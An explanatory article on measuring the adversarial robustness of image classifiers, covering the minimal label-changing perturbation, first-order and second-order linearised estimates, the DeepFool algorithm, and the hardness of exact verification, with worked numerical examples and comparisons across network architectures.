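# Linearised robustness measures for neural classifiers: estimating the smallest perturbation that changes a label, and comparing architectures

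## What does the smallest label-changing perturbation measure?

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a vector x of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel for a colour image), usually scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Most classifiers then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax doesn't change their order, so the predicted label is still the class with the highest logit.

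Write F(x) for the predicted label. As the pixel values change gradually, F(x) stays the same for a while and then jumps. The jumps happen at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. The distance from an image to that boundary is the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different label. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define it as

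ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) }

Here e is the vector of pixel changes and ‖e‖ is its length. The definition uses an infimum (inf) rather than a minimum because two logits tie exactly on the boundary, and the label may switch only just beyond it. The classifier is more robust at x when ρ(x) is larger. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, call this quantity pointwise robustness, while people who work on formal proofs about networks tend to call it the robustness radius or the minimum adversarial distortion.

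### Length depends on the norm

The definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a change. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the first changes by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. The ℓ2 norm of the change is its straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.4.

The choice of norm also affects which change is the smallest. Suppose a two-class classifier takes two pixel values, a and b, and its logit margin (the predicted class's logit minus the other one) is 3a + 4b − 2.8. At the image (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.7, and the label flips once the margin drops below zero. In ℓ2, the smallest change that brings the margin to zero lowers a by 0.084 and b by 0.112, a length of 0.14. In ℓ∞, it lowers both pixels by 0.1, a length of 0.1, because ℓ∞ counts only the largest pixel change, so the second pixel can move as far as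 the first without adding to the length.

A value of ρ(x) means almost nothing without its norm, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths of the same change can differ more as the number of pixels grows. For an image of n numbers, the ℓ2 length is between 1 and √n times the ℓ∞ length. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784 and √n is 28. Shifting every pixel of such an image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2.

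### The discovery of 2013

Researchers began studying this distance because it turned out to be so small. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the natural expectation that a network which recognises objects well should ignore tiny changes to the pixels. Given an image and a wrong label, they sought the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network output that label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. They described the exact problem as hard in general, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label (a measure of how far the network is from predicting it), and searched over the weight.

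The method worked on every network and image the team tried. The networks included small MNIST networks and AlexNet, a much larger network for ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose standard competition subset has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The team named the altered images adversarial examples, and they were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

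On MNIST, one network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of unperturbed test images. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or about 1.6 in ℓ2 norm, was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about seventeen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

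The direction of a change matters a great deal, and ρ(x) is a worst case over all directions, so it is a poor guide to how a network copes with ordinary noise. Fawzi and colleagues review theoretical results in which the distance to the boundary along a random direction is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the worst-case distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. For large images √d is large, so a network can tolerate a good deal of random noise even when ρ(x) is tiny.

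### Distance, error and accuracy under attack

Test error and ρ(x) measure different things, as a toy example from Fawzi and colleagues shows. Images of one class show a vertical stripe, and images of the other show a horizontal stripe. Every pixel of the first class is also brighter by an imperceptible amount, and every pixel of the second is darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using brightness alone, but a uniform shift of all pixels by slightly more than that amount changes the label. A classifier that used the stripe's orientation would also have zero error, but changing its label would require redrawing the stripe.

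The 2013 measurements hint that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Their test errors were 7.4%, 9.4% and 20%, and the average distortions needed to fool them were 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14, so the least accurate classifier was the hardest to fool. The evidence is thin (three linear models, one dataset), and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units in the same table had both a lower error (1.54%) and a slightly larger distortion (0.065) than the first linear model.

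A more common measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) object that someone has to choose that size in advance, often without good grounds, and that the resulting percentage doesn't show how much change a particular image tolerates. The percentage can also hide large differences between networks. Two networks might both classify 90% of images correctly under every perturbation up to size 0.1, but the labels of those images might change at 0.11 in one network and only at 0.3 in the other.

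A distance for each input avoids this. If we know ρ(x) for every test image and which images the network originally classified correctly, we can compute robust accuracy at any perturbation size as the fraction of test images that are correctly classified and have ρ(x) above that size. A single accuracy figure is not enough to recover the distances. Averages and curves over many inputs are all computed from ρ(x), but they raise separate problems when used to compare networks.

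The definition does not depend on the true label. Etmann and colleagues point out that one can therefore approximate ρ(x) on unlabelled images. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) builds on the same idea and proposes rejecting any input whose radius falls below a threshold at runtime, when the correct label is unavailable.

Because ρ(x) does not depend on the true label, a large value does not show that the prediction is correct. If an image is misclassified, a large ρ(x) means only that the mistake survives large perturbations. A classifier that labels every image "seven" has an infinite ρ(x) everywhere. Some authors use a measure that does depend on the true label. The "critical ε" of Bosman and colleagues is the largest perturbation under which the prediction provably remains correct. It agrees with ρ(x) in the ℓ∞ norm on correctly classified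 images but not on misclassified ones.

### Upper bounds, certified lower bounds and estimates

Most published values of ρ(x) are really something else: a bound on it, or a guess at it.

Any perturbation that changes the label gives an upper bound on ρ(x). If a perturbation of length 0.14 changes the label, then ρ(x) is at most 0.14, however the perturbation was found. Algorithms that search for such perturbations are called attacks, and those that try to find the shortest one are called minimum-norm attacks. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that repeats a linear approximation until the label changes. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack does not rule out a label-changing perturbation at the same radius, since a better search might have found one.

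A certified lower bound is a proof that no label change exists within some distance, say 0.09. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists the main ways to get one:

- formal verification, which analyses the network's equations directly
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote
- Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the outputs can change as the input moves

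A lower bound can be valid but useless, as zero always is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, found that the oldest method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, gave bounds close to zero for deep networks. Their method encloses each unit of the network between two straight lines and carries these through to the logits. On small networks where the exact smallest perturbation was known, the method's bounds were within a factor of two or three of it.

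Unlike a bound, an estimate can fall on either side of the true value. The first-order formula, which divides logit margins by the size of their gradients, gives an estimate. CLEVER, an earlier score by Weng and co-workers, is also an estimate, because it uses extreme-value statistics to approximate a lower bound without certifying it. If the upper bound is 0.14 and the certified lower bound is 0.09 in the same norm, an estimate of 0.2 must be wrong. An estimate of 0.11 could be right, but the two bounds can't confirm it.

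### The networks and the data

Which of these numbers a researcher can obtain depends heavily on the network. Three designs matter most below. All are convolutional, which means their layers slide small filters across the image and record the responses in grids called feature maps.

LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner published LeNet-5 in 1998 for reading handwritten characters. It alternates two convolutional layers with layers that shrink the feature maps, and ends with a few fully connected layers. It has only about 60,000 parameters. Later authors use the name LeNet loosely for small networks with the same basic design.

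Network-in-network, by Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), replaces the simple filter with a small neural network that slides across the image. It also drops the final fully connected layers and scores each class by averaging that class's feature map.

DenseNet, by Huang, Liu, van der Maaten and Weinberger (2016), arranges its layers in blocks. Within a block, every layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers. These short connections make very deep networks easier to train, and common versions have more than a hundred layers.

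Besides MNIST and ImageNet, the usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Some of the networks studied have also had adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The smallest label-changing perturbation is hard to find because of the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network. The most common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the set of active ReLUs stays fixed, the logits are linear functions of the pixels plus constants, and the nearest label change is easy to find. But as the input changes, units switch on and off, and each pattern of active units has its own linear function.

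In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note that a naive solver may have to split a network with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ separate cases. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ cases. Their algorithm could handle these networks because it postpones most of the splitting and in practice can ignore many units altogether. Even so, according to Weng and colleagues, checking a single input on a network of that size can take a few hours.

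A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximation is also hard. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the changes to all pixels), where n is the number of neurons. Both results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

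There are two ways to compute the exact value in practice. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for the state of a ReLU. For each rival class, they find the smallest ℓ∞ change that makes its logit equal to the predicted class's, then take the smallest of these changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the more usual procedure, a binary search. A program called a verifier checks whether any change within a given radius alters the label. If one does, the next query uses a smaller radius, and otherwise it uses a larger one. Ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001.

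Verifiers have improved much since 2017, and Troxell and colleagues write that modern ones can handle networks with millions of parameters. They also built test cases with known answers that exposed numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers and one bug, so even an "exact" distance deserves some caution. In their report on the field's annual contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call verification an open problem. The contest allows at most six hours for a whole set of related queries, or 3.6 minutes each if there are a hundred, and each query tests robustness at only one radius.

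Complete verification remains computationally impractical for the networks of interest here. Bosman and colleagues used it to compute reliable distributions of distances for small fully connected MNIST networks, but could not do the same for convolutional CIFAR-10 networks because it required too much computation.

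## How does a linear approximation estimate that distance?

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has a simple formula. The first-order estimate applies this formula to a deep network, treating the network as linear between the image and the decision boundary. DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly, each time from a new point.

### From one hyperplane to several

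Suppose there are two classes and the logit margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, w·x is the sum of each pixel times its weight, and b is a constant. The label changes where m(x) = 0. These points form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two pixels and a plane when there are three.

A change e to the pixels changes the margin by w·e, so reaching the hyperplane takes w·e = −m(x). In the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |w·e| to ‖w‖ times ‖e‖, and the two are equal only when e points along w or directly against it. No change shorter than m(x)/‖w‖ can therefore bring the margin to zero, and one of exactly that length does:

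e = −m(x) w / ‖w‖²

In the earlier two-pixel example, w = (3, 4) has length 5 and the margin is 0.7, so the formula gives 0.7/5 = 0.14, as before. The numerator is how far the margin has to fall, and the denominator is how much it falls per unit of distance in the steepest direction.

With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own margin, mₖ(x), which is the predicted class's logit minus the logit of class k. If all the logits are linear, each equation mₖ(x) = 0 defines a hyperplane, and the inputs that keep the predicted label fill a region bounded by these hyperplanes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this region as a polyhedron containing the image. The shortest way out is through the nearest face, so the distance to the region's boundary is the smallest of the distances from the image to the hyperplanes.

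The logit margins of a deep network are not linear, but very close to a given image they usually behave as if they were. The gradient ∇mₖ(x) lists how fast the margin changes as each pixel changes, and for a small change e the margin is approximately mₖ(x) + ∇mₖ(x)·e. Putting the gradient in place of w gives the first-order estimate, which Etmann and colleagues call linearised robustness:

ρ̃(x) = min { mₖ(x) / ‖∇mₖ(x)‖ : k ≠ F(x) }

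Suppose a network with three classes gives a two-pixel image the logits 5, 3 and 2. The network predicts the first class, whose margins over the other two are 2 and 3. If the gradients of those margins are (0, 4) and (6, 8), their ℓ2 lengths are 4 and 10. Dividing each margin by the length of its gradient gives distances of 2/4 = 0.5 for the second class and 3/10 = 0.3 for the third, so the estimate is 0.3. The third class is nearer than the runner-up because its margin, though larger at the start, falls two and a half times as fast.

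In this example, the shortest way to tie the runner-up with the predicted class is to lower the second pixel by 0.5. In the linear approximation, the third class's logit is then 1 above the other two, so this tie is not on the decision boundary. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) noted in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that the smallest change that ties a chosen class with the predicted one doesn't guarantee that the chosen class wins. They showed that the smallest of these changes over all classes is still the smallest change that alters the linearised network's label.

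Huang's group and the DeepFool team both published this formula in 2015. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues derived it for a family of norms in order to train networks with larger distances. They credited Huang's group with an independent derivation, and showed that for a linear classifier the formula reduces to the margin of a support vector machine, an older method that places the hyperplane as far as possible from the training points. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), Jakubovitz and Giryes state the ℓ2 version for logits and attribute it to the DeepFool paper. Etmann's group, who cite both 2018 papers for similar formulas, added a condition under which the estimate is exact.

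### When the estimate is exact

Let l(x) be the radius of the largest ball around x inside which every logit is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Etmann and colleagues proved that if l(x) ≥ ρ(x), then ρ̃(x) = ρ(x).

The proof only has to consider perturbations inside the ball, because some label change exists at distance ρ(x) or just beyond. Inside the ball each margin equals its linear approximation, so a perturbation e makes class k score higher than the predicted class exactly when ∇mₖ(x)·e < −mₖ(x). The hyperplane formula then gives the length of the shortest such perturbation for each class, and the smallest of these lengths is ρ(x).

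The condition refers to ρ(x), which is unknown, but it can be tested with the estimate ρ̃(x) instead. If ρ̃(x) is smaller than l(x), the predicted tie lies inside the ball, where the linear approximation has no error, so the prediction is right. For a ReLU network, the hyperplane formula also gives a safe value for l(x). As long as no unit switches, the input to each ReLU is an affine function of the pixels, so the distance at which that unit switches is the absolute value of its input divided by the norm of the input's gradient. The smallest of these distances over all units is a radius within which no unit switches.

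Etmann's group point out that nearly all leading classification networks of the time were piecewise affine, but that the condition is "typically violated in practice". A large network has so many units that some tend to switch long before the label changes. The result can still hold approximately if the slopes don't change much along the way.

If the slopes do change, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ρ(x). Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls at a rate of 4, which gives an estimate of 0.5. At distance 0.25, where the margin is 1, a unit in the network switches and the rate changes. The margin then reaches zero at distance 1.25 if the new rate is 1, or at 0.3 if it is 20. The estimate is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the margin's value and slope at the image.

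Jakubovitz and Giryes proved that the estimate ρ̃(x) is at least the smallest logit margin divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the table of every logit's derivative with respect to every pixel, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the three-class example, if the logits' gradients are (3, 4), (3, 0) and (−3, −4), the bound is 0.18, while the estimate is 0.3. The inequality gives a reason to expect networks with small Jacobians to be more robust, and Jakubovitz and Giryes used it to motivate a training penalty. But because it bounds the estimate and not the distance itself, it does not guarantee that perturbations smaller than the bound leave the label unchanged.

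The estimate is least reliable where the gradient is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number gives a huge distance even if the margin drops steeply a little farther out. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant, such as 0.000001, to the denominator in their training loss. This prevents numerical problems but doesn't make the distance more accurate.

For a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that its layers add), the estimate is also the length of the image's projection onto the gradient of the nearest class's margin. Doubling every pixel of the input to such a network doubles every logit, so each margin mₖ(x) equals x·∇mₖ(x), as Etmann and colleagues show from a theorem of Euler's. For images of a given length, the estimate is therefore larger when the margin's gradient lines up more closely with the image. The group used this to explain why the gradients of more robust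 networks often look recognisably like the images. Most networks have bias terms, which add a correction that can be large.

### Other norms

Changing the norm changes only the denominator, which is the dual norm of the margin's gradient g. The dual norm is the largest value of |g·e| over all perturbations e of length 1, so it is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can lower a linear margin. Lowering a margin m to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least m divided by the dual norm, and some perturbation of exactly that length does so.

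If the ℓp norm measures the perturbation, the dual norm is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The table applies this to the three-class example.

| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the gradient | Distance to second class | Distance to third class | Shortest change to the third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/10 = 0.3 | (−0.18, −0.24) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 (sum of sizes) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/14 = 0.214 | (−0.214, −0.214) |
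| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ (largest size) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/8 = 0.375 | (0, −0.375) |

In ℓ∞, every pixel can change by the full amount without increasing the distance, so the formula adds up all the slopes. In ℓ1, the distance is the total change across all pixels, so the smallest perturbation changes only the pixel with the steepest slope.

The nearest class can depend on the norm. If two rival classes both have a margin of 1, and the gradients of those margins are (5, 0) and (3, 3), the ℓ2 distances are 0.2 and 0.236, but the ℓ∞ distances are 0.2 and 0.167. A perturbation that is nearly the shortest in one norm may therefore point toward a class that is not the nearest in another, so one should recompute the minimum over all rival classes for each norm rather than convert the final length.

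### Why logits and not probabilities

For confident predictions, the estimated distance depends heavily on whether one linearises the logits or the softmax probabilities, even though the two highest probabilities tie at the same inputs as the two highest logits. Huang's group applied the formula to the softmax outputs. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) also describes DeepFool in terms of softmax values.

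With two classes and a logit margin z, the difference between the two probabilities is tanh(z/2). Its gradient is the gradient of z divided by 2cosh²(z/2). The probability-based estimate is the first divided by the length of the second:

tanh(z/2) · 2cosh²(z/2) / ‖∇z‖ = 2 sinh(z/2) cosh(z/2) / ‖∇z‖ = sinh(z) / ‖∇z‖

The logit-based estimate is z/‖∇z‖, so the probability-based estimate is larger by a factor of sinh(z)/z. This factor is only 1.18 at z = 1, but it is about 15 at z = 5, where the predicted class has a probability of 99.3%, and about 1,100 at z = 10. If the logit margin is exactly linear, the logit-based estimate equals ρ(x) and the probability-based estimate is too large by this factor.

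The cause is that softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1. The probability's gradient is then nearly zero, although the logits are still changing at their usual rate. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the same saturation in a study of how to attach reliable sets of possible labels to predictions. That paper also treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the highest logit, which can't be true in general, because adding 10 to every logit raises the highest one without moving the boundary.

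A logit-based estimate also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 2 keeps their order, so the decision boundary and ρ(x) don't change. Each margin and its gradient double, so their ratio is unchanged. But if this doubling takes z from 5 to 10, the probability-based estimate grows by a factor of cosh(5), about 74. Two networks can differ a lot in the scale of their logits, so a ranking based on probabilities could reflect which network is more confident.

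The logit margin without the division has the same defect, because it doubles when the logits do. Elsayed and colleagues distinguish the margin in the output space, which can be computed exactly for a deep network, from the margin in the input space, which is hard to compute exactly but is usually the one of practical interest.

Huang's group were less exposed to the problem because their training method takes only a direction from the formula and sets the length of the perturbation separately. DeepFool uses the length as well. In a two-class network with linear logits and z = 5, its first step would be about 15 times too long if computed from probabilities, and the algorithm would stop there because the label had changed. With more than two classes, using probabilities also changes the direction, since each probability depends on every logit. *deepfool.py*, a short implementation on GitHub,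 is written for networks that output their values before softmax, which avoids both errors.

### The cost in gradients

Computing ρ̃(x) takes one forward pass for the logits and one backward pass per class for the gradients. That means ten backward passes for an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image and a thousand for an ImageNet image. The gradient of the training loss takes a single backward pass whatever the number of classes. Huang and colleagues therefore put the computation for the class-by-class formula at K times that for the loss gradient, where K is the number of classes, and used the loss gradient in their training experiments.

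The usual way to save time is to consider only the classes with the highest scores. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, limits DeepFool by default to the ten classes in which the network is most confident. For training on ImageNet, Elsayed's group used a single rival class, because adding more increased computation without improving their results. But when the aim is measurement, leaving classes out can raise the estimated minimum distance and never lower it. In the three-class example, the runner-up alone gives 0.5, while the full formula gives 0.3.

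### DeepFool step by step

The gradient at x describes the margin near x, and by the time a perturbation reaches the boundary the slope may be quite different. DeepFool deals with this by recomputing the gradient along the way. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Start at the image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the margin m(xᵢ) and its gradient at the current point xᵢ.
3. Add the step rᵢ = −m(xᵢ) ∇m(xᵢ) / ‖∇m(xᵢ)‖², which is the shortest one that brings the linear approximation to zero.
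4. If the label is still the original one, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop, add up all the steps, and multiply the total by 1.02.

With more than two classes, step 2 computes the original label's margin over every other class and each margin's gradient. Step 3 then moves the input to the nearest linearised boundary. The margins are always measured from the original label, but the target class can change between iterations. The loop ends as soon as any other class has the highest logit. For ℓ∞ and other norms, the algorithm uses the dual-norm formula instead of the ℓ2 one.

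DeepFool's first step has length ρ̃(x), so the first-order estimate equals the length of DeepFool's perturbation after one iteration, without the extra 2%. According to Mickisch and colleagues, Jiang and co-workers used a single-step version, aimed at a chosen class, as the basis for a measure that correlates with the gap between a network's training and test performance.

A one-dimensional example shows what repeating the linear approximation adds. Let the margin at distance t from the image along a fixed direction be m(t) = 2 − 4t + 1.5t², which first reaches zero at t = 2/3.

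| Current t | Margin | Slope | Next t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −2.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0.034 | −2.05 | 0.666 |

The first-order estimate of 0.5 is 25% too short. After two steps the error is 2.5%, and after three it is about 0.03%.

The example also shows why the extra 2% is needed. This margin gets less steep with distance, so every linear approximation reaches zero slightly too early, and each new point is still on the original side of the boundary. Without the extra 2%, the label would never change, and with perfect arithmetic the loop would run forever. Multiplying the third value by 1.02 gives 0.680, which is past the boundary. The comments in *deepfool.py* say this overshoot stops the updates from vanishing, and the script also has a default limit of 50 iterations.

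In one dimension, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a root. An image has many pixels but m(x) = 0 is only one equation, so its solutions form a surface, and each iteration moves to the nearest point on a flat approximation of that surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class algorithm as the normal flow method, a known variant of Newton's method for such problems. A convergence analysis exists for this method.

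The algorithm can converge to a point on the boundary that is not the nearest one. The DeepFool paper describes it as greedy and says it is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation. The paper also reports that the perturbations found in practice are very small and are believed to be good approximations of the minimal ones.

One source of error is that a step can go past the boundary. If the margin at distance t is 2 − 4t − 1.5t², it falls faster as t grows and reaches zero at t = 0.431. The first step lands at 0.5, where the label has already changed, so the loop ends. With the overshoot, the result is 0.51, which is 18% too long. Searching back along the line toward the image would remove this error, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

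The direction can be wrong too. The perturbation to the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary, because otherwise moving along the boundary would shorten it. DeepFool adds up steps in different directions, so its total perturbation may not be perpendicular. For example, if the margin is a² + 4b² − 4 and the starting point is (2, 1), the first-order estimate is 0.447. DeepFool's first three steps add up to a perturbation of length 0.566, before the overshoot, while the nearest boundary point is 0.558 away. The difference is small here because the boundary curves gently, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee a small difference. A later variant, SuperDeepFool, adds a correction for the direction.

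Unlike the first-order estimate, DeepFool provides an upper bound on ρ(x), though this depends on the implementation. When DeepFool fails on an image, Mickisch's group add Gaussian noise and try again from the noisy version. The length of the resulting perturbation is a bound for the original image only if it includes the noise. The published algorithm also doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so its result may not be a valid image. The CleverHans version has settings for the lowest and highest pixel values, which default to 0 and 1.

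An upper bound does not determine how far below it the true distance lies. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) later addressed this in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* by bounding the error of an estimate obtained by searching for a root of the margin.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

DeepFool had two main alternatives when it appeared. The optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues is slow because it solves a series of minimisation problems for each image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computes one gradient of the training loss and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, according to the gradient's sign.

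Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method on six networks. They ran the optimiser on all of these except the two largest, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which are convolutional networks for ImageNet. For each image they divided the perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's, then averaged over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). The table gives each older method's average as a multiple of DeepFool's, and the time per image.

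| Network | Size, fast gradient sign | Size, Szegedy's optimiser | Time, DeepFool | Time, fast gradient sign | Time, Szegedy's optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 5.0 | 1.25 | 110 ms | 20 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.5 | 1.1 | 50 ms | 10 ms | over 2 s |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 1.04 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 220 ms | 50 ms | over 7 s |
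| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 13 | not run | 510 ms | 50 ms | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | not run | 800 ms | 80 ms | not run |

The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop, so times are comparable within a row but not between the two groups. DeepFool took about four to ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method and was at least thirty times faster than the optimiser. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were shorter on average in every row, and so closer in length to ρ(x).

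The gap to the fast gradient sign method comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The team had no general rule for choosing ε, so for each network they used the smallest value that fooled 90% of the images. Even an image whose label would have changed at a tenth of that ε got the full amount, so a separate search for each image would have given shorter perturbations. The method also moves every pixel by the same amount, which is best for ℓ∞ but makes perturbations larger than necessary in ℓ2. When the team repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's advantage was smaller but still clear, with fast gradient sign perturbations 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 times in ℓ2.

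To compare directions alone, Huang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they perturbed MNIST images by the same ℓ2 length in three directions and measured the accuracy of a LeNet, for lengths up to 4. The direction from the class-by-class formula reduced accuracy slightly more than the plain gradient of the loss, and both reduced it much more than the sign of the gradient. So, at least in ℓ2, most of the improvement comes from using the gradient rather than its sign, and choosing the nearest class adds a little.

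DeepFool's advantage in accuracy over the optimiser is less certain. The differences range from 4% to 30%, and the smallest is between published averages of 0.023 and 0.024, a gap close to the rounding error. The optimiser, as Szegedy's team defined it, also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. DeepFool's published algorithm lacks this restriction, which can only make perturbations longer. DeepFool is clearly faster, and its speed made measurements on ImageNet practical.

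The DeepFool team also checked whether a rough measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. They trained a network-in-network a little further on fast gradient sign examples, at a low learning rate, and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method after each pass through the data. DeepFool's measurements showed a drop in robustness after the first pass. The fast gradient sign measurements did not show this drop and exaggerated the effect of the training.

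## What does a second-order estimate add?

The first-order estimate assumes that the logit margin keeps falling at the rate it has at the image. A second-order estimate also uses the rate at which that slope changes. It replaces the margin near x with a quadratic model:

m(x + e) ≈ m + g·e + ½ eᵀHe

Let m be the margin over one rival class at x, g its gradient, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry of H in row i and column j is the rate at which the margin's slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For a perturbation e, eᵀHe is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the changes e makes to pixels i and j. All distances below are in the ℓ2 norm.

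### Moving along the gradient

The simplest second-order estimate keeps the direction of the first-order one, straight against the gradient, and corrects only the length. After a distance t in that direction, the model's margin is

m − ‖g‖t + ½κt²

where κ is the curvature along the line, equal to uᵀHu for the unit vector u = g/‖g‖. The margin first reaches zero at

t = 2m / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² − 2κm))

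If κ is zero, the second-order estimate reduces to the first-order one, m/‖g‖. The table shows the estimate for other values of κ when m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4.

| κ | Square root | Distance t |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| above 4 | not real | no crossing |

When κ is negative, the margin falls faster and faster, so the boundary is nearer than the first-order estimate suggests. A positive κ flattens the slope and puts the boundary farther away. At κ = 4 the margin touches zero and then rises again, and above 4 it starts rising before it reaches zero. In general, the margin never reaches zero when κ exceeds ‖g‖²/(2m).

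Even if the quadratic model never reaches zero, the network's real margin may still do so farther from the image. Averaging the estimate over many images therefore requires a rule for these cases. Dropping them would remove the images on which the margin flattens most, which would probably make the average too low.

The case κ = 3 is the one-dimensional example on which DeepFool took three steps to get from 0 to 0.666. The quadratic formula gives the exact answer, 2/3, in one step, but only because the margin in this example is exactly quadratic.

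The second-order estimate is at most twice the first-order one when κ is positive, because the square root then lies between 0 and ‖g‖, but it can be any fraction of the first-order one when κ is negative. This downward correction helps most where the gradient is close to zero and the first-order estimate is least reliable. For example, if m = 2, ‖g‖ = 0.01 and κ = −4, the first-order estimate is 200 and the second-order estimate is just under 1.

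### Leaving the gradient line

The shortest path to the quadratic model's curved boundary may not lie along the gradient, unlike the shortest path to a hyperplane. The full problem is to find the shortest perturbation e, in any direction, for which m + g·e + ½ eᵀHe = 0.

At the solution, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires

e = −η(g + He)

for some number η, chosen so that the model's margin is zero. The vector g + He is the model's gradient at the end of the perturbation. The condition therefore means that the perturbation runs directly against the gradient at the point where it arrives, while the first-order formula uses the gradient at the point where it starts.

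Several perturbations can satisfy this equation. The shortest is one for which 1 + ηλ is at least zero for every eigenvalue λ of H. These eigenvalues are the curvatures of the margin along a set of perpendicular directions.

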